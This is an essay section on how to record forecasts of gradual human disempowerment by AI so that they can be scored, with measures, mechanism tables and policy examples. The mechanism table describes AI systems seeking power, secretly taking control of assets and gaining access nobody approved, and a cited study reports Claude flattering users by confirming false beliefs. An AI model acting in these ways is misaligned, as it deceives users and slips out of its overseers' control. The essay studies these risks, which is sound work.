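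This would distort the scores of everyone who forecasts permanent disempowerment. Suppose it happens in 30 out of 100 possible worlds, and people can check forecasts only in the other 70. Under the log score, a forecaster who correctly gave it a 30 percent chance scores −0.36 in those 70 worlds, while one who gave it 1 percent gets a better score of −0.01. The log score rewards honest probabilities only if people can apply it whatever happens.

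The forecast that people will permanently lose their influence is also hard to confirm, because at any date a scorer can establish only that they have not yet regained it. Marx's claim about the largest firms did not require permanence, so it would have been true in 2018 even if the trend had reversed a year later.

Some versions of the outcome would leave people to score the forecast. After an extreme concentration of power, a few people could still check it, although they would control the records. Under relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably and have plenty of time to check it. But they would depend on AI for their figures and, as in Davidson's best case for the paper, might no longer want to hear that they had lost anything.

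## How to record a disempowerment forecast so that it can be scored

Since permanent disempowerment might leave nobody able to score a forecast of it, forecasters should also make smaller forecasts that resolve while people can still check them and act on the results. Each forecast needs an outcome with a measure and a date, a list of mechanisms with probabilities, some early signs that would distinguish the mechanisms, and a judge. The measure is the hardest part to choose, because many proposed measures could change in the same way in a good future as in a bad one.

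### The outcome and its date

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud says that anyone measuring disempowerment has to define what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it. He once suggested watching the rate of sexually transmitted diseases, because a large fall could mean that people were isolated and living in virtual reality, but it could also mean that public health had improved. He adds that clear evidence may come very late, as it does for a turkey that takes each daily feeding as more evidence that the farmer is on its side.

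Governments already publish the labour share, but it measures a step towards disempowerment. Pensioners, for example, earn no wages and still have considerable political influence. A more direct measure would take all the national policy proposals on which surveys find a clear majority for or against, and compare how often the government adopts the popular ones and the unpopular ones. If it adopts 45 percent of the popular proposals and 20 percent of the unpopular ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. A gap near zero would suggest that public opinion no longer affects policy.

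This measure would fail if AI shaped what people wanted, because the gap could stay wide even though people had lost their influence. The forecast would therefore need a second measure for culture.

Duvenaud also expects people to manipulate any measure that matters. He imagines hybrids of humans and AI demanding that the law count them as human. If they succeeded, the share of GDP that goes to humans could look high while most of the money went to machines. A forecaster using that measure can protect it a little by defining "human" at the start and keeping that definition even if the legal one changes.

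Relative and absolute disempowerment need separate dates. In the same interview, Duvenaud says that people might live comfortably for a long time while a machine economy grows around them, and only later have to compete with it for land or energy. Someone who agrees could assign a substantial probability to relative disempowerment by 2040 and almost none to absolute disempowerment. Both forecasts should cover only whether people have lost their influence by the stated date, not whether the loss is permanent.

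### The labour-share baseline

Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century, and expect it to fall towards zero if AI replaces human work. Some economists stress that it has already fallen. Autor and his co-authors found that the labour share in manufacturing dropped substantially between 1982 and 2012, long before AI could have caused it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) put the labour share at 53.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, the lowest in its series.

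The two figures may not contradict each other, since a labour share depends on which parts of the economy it covers and how it treats the self-employed. But a forecaster has to choose one. Suppose he writes in 2026 that the labour share will be below 55 percent in 2035. On the BLS series, the share was already below 55 percent when he wrote this, though someone thinking of the 60 percent figure would consider it a bold forecast.

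The forecaster should name both the agency and the release that counts, for instance the one published two years after the quarter in question, because the agency revises its figures. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports a preliminary BLS figure of 54.1 percent for the labour share in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947. BLS had published a lower figure, 53.8 percent, for the quarter before, so both can have been record lows only if BLS then revised the earlier figure upwards. BLS routinely makes such revisions, and one release in 2026 changed the hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. A forecast that the labour share would drop below 54 percent would have come true in one release and become false in the next.

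The sector and the units matter too. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2026), a page in the Federal Reserve's economic database, shows that the labour share in nonfinancial corporations fell by 0.7 percent, not 0.7 percentage points, in the year to the third quarter of 2025. A fall of 0.7 percent would take a labour share of 60 percent to 59.6 percent, while a fall of 0.7 percentage points would take it to 59.3 percent.

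Finally, the forecaster should write down what he would expect to happen without AI. If he thinks the labour share would have drifted down to 52 percent by 2035 anyway, a result of 51 percent is very weak evidence that AI replaced anyone.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table below lists four mechanisms from the previous section and the expected effect of each on four observable indicators. Kulveit and his co-authors predict the effects on the labour share and state revenue in the first row. The other entries are inferences from how each mechanism would work.

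| Mechanism | Labour share | Ownership of capital | State revenue | Delegation of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition replaces people | Falls towards zero, probably soonest where competition is fiercest | People keep legal ownership, but AI manages more and more of the capital | Moves from taxes on wages to taxes on AI profits | Spreads openly through companies and government offices, mainly to save money |
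| A few people take or keep power | May fall, but a coup could happen first | Passes to a small group or comes under its control | Comes from a few firms that the group controls | AI obeys the group, and everyone else loses the power to overrule it |
| AI systems seek power | Need not change beforehand | AI systems gain control of assets without people noticing | Need not change beforehand | AI systems gain access that nobody approved, and conceal it |
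| Emergencies hand decisions to AI | Changes little at first | Changes little at first | Comes from the same taxes, with more borrowing in each crisis | Jumps in government after each crisis and does not fall back |

The labour share is the easiest of the four to measure, but it does little to distinguish the first two mechanisms. Suppose a forecaster thinks competition is 40 percent likely to be the cause of disempowerment and a small group 25 percent likely. Competition then has 62 percent of their combined probability. If a ten-point fall in the labour share is 90 percent likely under competition and 70 percent likely under a small group, observing that fall raises the 62 percent only to 67 percent.

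Suppose he learns instead that a few leaders can still overrule their AI systems but everyone else no longer can. If that was 20 percent likely under competition and 80 percent likely under a small group, his probability for competition falls from 62 to 29 percent. This sign is far more useful than the first, but no statistical agency publishes it.

### Choosing early signs

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's method for finding informative signs. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and other extreme risks and three very good general forecasters, asking which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions that could later be settled. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would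 change their own estimates of that risk.

A useful sign has to be reasonably likely as well as dramatic. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10 percent chance. One event would raise this to 60 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening. Another has a 40 percent chance, and would raise the estimate to 16 percent if it happened and lower it to 6 percent if it did not. Learning whether the first event happened would change the estimate by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with almost 5 points for the second.

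Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. That number is very uncertain because there were only eight forecasters. One of the best questions was about what McCaslin and colleagues call administrative disempowerment. The question resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as keeping 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3 percent of residents for three months.

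The thresholds are exact, but the answer to the question would not show which mechanism was responsible. A dictator could use AI to keep people from voting, an AI system could do so for its own purposes, or a badly run election office could do so by accident. To find signs for a disempowerment forecast, researchers could repeat the interviews and ask how much each event would shift people's belief from one mechanism to another.

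### Measuring who decides

Many proposed signs measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, objects that this does not separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. Programmers who let AI write all their code, for example, may just get more done. The post suggests sending some bad decisions to people who approve AI decisions, to test whether they are rubber-stamping them. A commenter points out that overseers can also fail because their institution responds slowly or fears liability. If officials catch 45 of 50 planted errors but their agency corrects only ten, the officials are competent but have little influence. The test should therefore count how many errors are corrected as well as how many are caught.

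In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose counting decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision by themselves. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members to settle the decision. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

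In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so ten such coalitions are possible. If AI systems take two of the seats, the minimal coalitions still have three members, but only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If AI takes a third seat, the three AI systems can decide everything without the two remaining people, who can no longer decide anything on their own. If instead all five members are people and the chair gains the power to decide alone, the smallest coalition shrinks from three people to one.

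Power concentration makes the coalitions smaller, while in the outcome described in the 2025 paper, AI systems replace their human members. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the loss of agency reaches its endpoint when a single minimal coalition settles every choice. That coalition could be a few people or a few AI systems, so a scorer would have to check who was in it.

Counting seats would miss one of the three pathways, in which AI chooses the options that people vote on. Five people who vote freely between two plans have less influence than they seem to if an AI system drew up both plans and discarded the alternatives. It would help to record how often people choose an option that the AI did not propose.

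### Conversations with an AI model

The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had also worked on the 2025 paper.

They consider a person disempowered in a situation if his beliefs are false, his value judgments are not really his own, or his actions go against his values. Because a conversation seldom shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

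Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. The usual cause was flattery, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were spying on him. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, there were signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent, there were signs that they had acted against their values. For example, some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people may not notice the harm or return to report it.

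Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8 percent) than in those about software (under 1 percent). It also seems to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. But the evidence for the increase comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who give ratings may have changed, so the random sample from December 2025 is a better baseline.

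To use this baseline in 2035, someone would have to rate new conversations in the same way, but the AI model that did the original rating may no longer be available. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave it, which helps. It would also help to keep a set of conversations that people have rated, so that researchers could check whether a new model applies the same standard.

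The study by Sharma and colleagues doesn't measure the outcome in the 2025 paper, because a society could lose control of its government while its members held accurate beliefs and acted on their own values. It also doesn't measure most of the mechanism, because a company could replace its whole staff with AI without affecting the study's figures. Sharma and colleagues also don't count a lost skill as disempowering if people can still see the world accurately and act on their values, as when they navigate by GPS instead of the stars.

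They do suggest a connection. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from what people want. The study offers one piece of evidence about how this could start, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. A company that trains its AI to win approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. This is relevant to the cultural part of the mechanism, where companies compete to give people what they like.

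### A dashboard and an index

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics, as well as plans for identifying warning signs. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence on important functions of society and news about gradual disempowerment. Such indicators mostly concern the mechanism, since they can show AI taking over roles from people but not whether people still get what they want. They also can't show whether competition is the reason AI is taking over those roles.

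Deger Turan, who runs Metaculus and co-authored the 2025 paper, has been working with Kulveit and others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud says it would turn the hypothesis into concrete questions, so that experts and good forecasters could disagree with it without writing their own paper. Metaculus lists three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for advanced AI in 2030 and threats to American democracy, but none on gradual disempowerment.

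An index of this kind combines forecasts on many questions into one number, which would be a drawback here. Suppose the index rises because wages are falling, then stays level because wages recover while a small group takes over the government. A reader who saw only the total would think nothing had changed. It would be better to publish one index for the outcome and one for each mechanism.

### Grading before the end

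A long forecast can be graded in stages. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. In early 2026 two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace.

Grading a scenario by its overall pace measures outcomes but not their causes. Progress might have been slower than in the scenario because companies had less computing power or because AI helped researchers less than expected. The second error would matter much more for the later part of the scenario, where AI speeds up its own development. To grade the mechanism, forecasters would need to score that speed-up separately and say in advance how they would measure it.

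Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, to test forecasting methods against the past. They are training AI models only on text written before a certain year, such as 1930. They can then check how much probability a model assigns to real newspaper headlines from 1940, and use the most accurate method to forecast from the present.

A question can give away its answer. If a visitor from the future asked whether you were worried about Lithuania invading Canada, you would start to worry. Asking a model to write headlines instead avoids this, but then the score can depend mostly on style. One model may do badly just because it did not guess a president's new nickname. This is the earlier problem of dividing mechanisms too finely, since different nicknames turn one event into many possible headlines.

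### Who judges

Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* points out that an index could be biased if the people who choose its questions are biased. Bright Line Watch chose the questions for that index, and the essay raises the question of whether the group is as nonpartisan as it claims. For a disempowerment forecast, supporters of the hypothesis and sceptics could each choose half of the signs.

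Kulveit and Tom Davidson would probably attribute the same events to different causes, so neither should be the only judge. Several judges could each write down a probability for every mechanism before they discuss the case, and the scorer could then average their probabilities.

Judges in 2045 may also depend on AI for their information, so it would be wise to store copies of the forecast and its baseline data in several countries and to have some people practise checking the figures by hand.

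### An illustrative record

The record below is an example. Its probabilities are invented and are not anyone's forecast.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Public opinion has almost no effect on national policy in at least three G7 countries. |
| Measure | The gap between how often governments adopt popular and unpopular proposals is under 5 percentage points. |
| Baseline | The same gap for 2006 to 2025, which researchers calculate before the forecast begins. They leave out any country where it is already under 15 points. |
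| Date | Proposals made from 2036 to 2040, with four years for governments to adopt them. The judges decide in 2045. |
| Probability of the outcome | 10 percent |
| Mechanisms, if the outcome happens | Competition replaces people, 40 percent; a few people take or keep power, 25 percent; AI systems seek power, 15 percent; emergencies hand decisions to AI, 10 percent |
| Residual probability | 10 percent for anything else |
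| Early signs, checked in 2030 and 2035 | The BLS labour share two years after first publication; who owns and manages capital; the share of tax revenue that comes from wages; how many planted errors officials catch and agencies correct |
| Judges | Five people, two chosen by supporters of the hypothesis, two by sceptics and one by the other four |

The outcome covers both power concentration and the loss of all human influence, because public opinion would stop mattering in either case. A scorer can then compare all the mechanisms on one outcome, but the record would need a separate entry for whether any humans remained in control.

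If the outcome does not happen, the forecaster scores log 0.9, or −0.11. If it happens because a few people took power, he scores −2.30 for the outcome and −1.39 for the mechanism, a total of −3.69. His mechanism score is slightly better than the −1.61 he would have scored by giving all five categories an equal chance.

The record also needs a rule for cases that fit more than one category. Suppose companies replace most workers, and a general then takes over a country that no longer needs those workers. If both causes were necessary, the record needs a category for the combination, with its own probability.

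### Choosing a policy before the outcome

A government can't wait until 2045 to find out which mechanism is at work. Suppose it can adopt only one of two policies. Policy A is an agreement between countries to limit competition in replacing people with AI. It removes 80 percent of the expected harm if competition is the mechanism, but only 10 percent if a small group is trying to take power. Policy B keeps enough trained people in public offices to take decisions back from AI, and removes 40 percent of the expected harm in either case. For simplicity, suppose the two mechanisms would do equal harm and are the only ones possible.

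If the probability of competition is 70 percent, Policy A removes 59 percent of the expected harm (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10) and Policy B removes 40 percent. If the probability is 30 percent, Policy A removes only 31 percent, so Policy B is better. The government should switch to Policy B when the probability of competition falls below about 43 percent. Two advisers who agree on how likely disempowerment is could therefore still recommend different policies.

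The example also shows how much early signs of the mechanism could help. If the government knew the mechanism before choosing, it would pick A for competition and B for a power grab. It could then expect to remove 68 percent of the harm instead of 59 at odds of 70 to 30, and 52 percent instead of 40 at odds of 30 to 70. No real sign is that reliable, so these gains are an upper limit on the harm better measurement could prevent in this case.

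### Causes that nobody has listed

One objection is that the real cause may be one nobody has thought of, as the history of forecasting might lead us to expect, and nobody can give a probability to an event they cannot describe.

A forecaster doesn't have to describe a mechanism nobody has foreseen, because the residual probability, which is reserved for unlisted mechanisms, covers it. Forecasters can also often list a mechanism without knowing its details. Nobody in 1867 could have foreseen the housing markets of the 2000s, but Ricardo had explained half a century earlier how owners gain when land is scarce. A list of mechanisms from the rival theories of the time would have included something close to the right answer. Today, too, the best source of mechanisms to list is what a forecast's critics say will happen instead.

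If someone describes a new mechanism in 2030, forecasters can add a category for it from then on and take its probability from the residual. The scorer should still judge earlier forecasts by the old list. Otherwise a forecaster could wait until the cause was nearly obvious and then claim to have allowed for it.

The size of the residual is much harder to estimate. One could count how often past forecasts came true through unlisted causes, but people mostly remember the surprising cases, so the count would be too high. The size can change which policy is better. Suppose the odds between the two known mechanisms remain 70 to 30, and that Policy A would do nothing against an unlisted mechanism while Policy B would still remove 40 percent of the harm. Policy B is then better once the residual exceeds about 32 percent. But if Policy B would also fail against an unlisted mechanism, Policy A remains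 better however large the residual is. A government that is very unsure about the cause should therefore ask which of its policies would work against causes it has not thought of.
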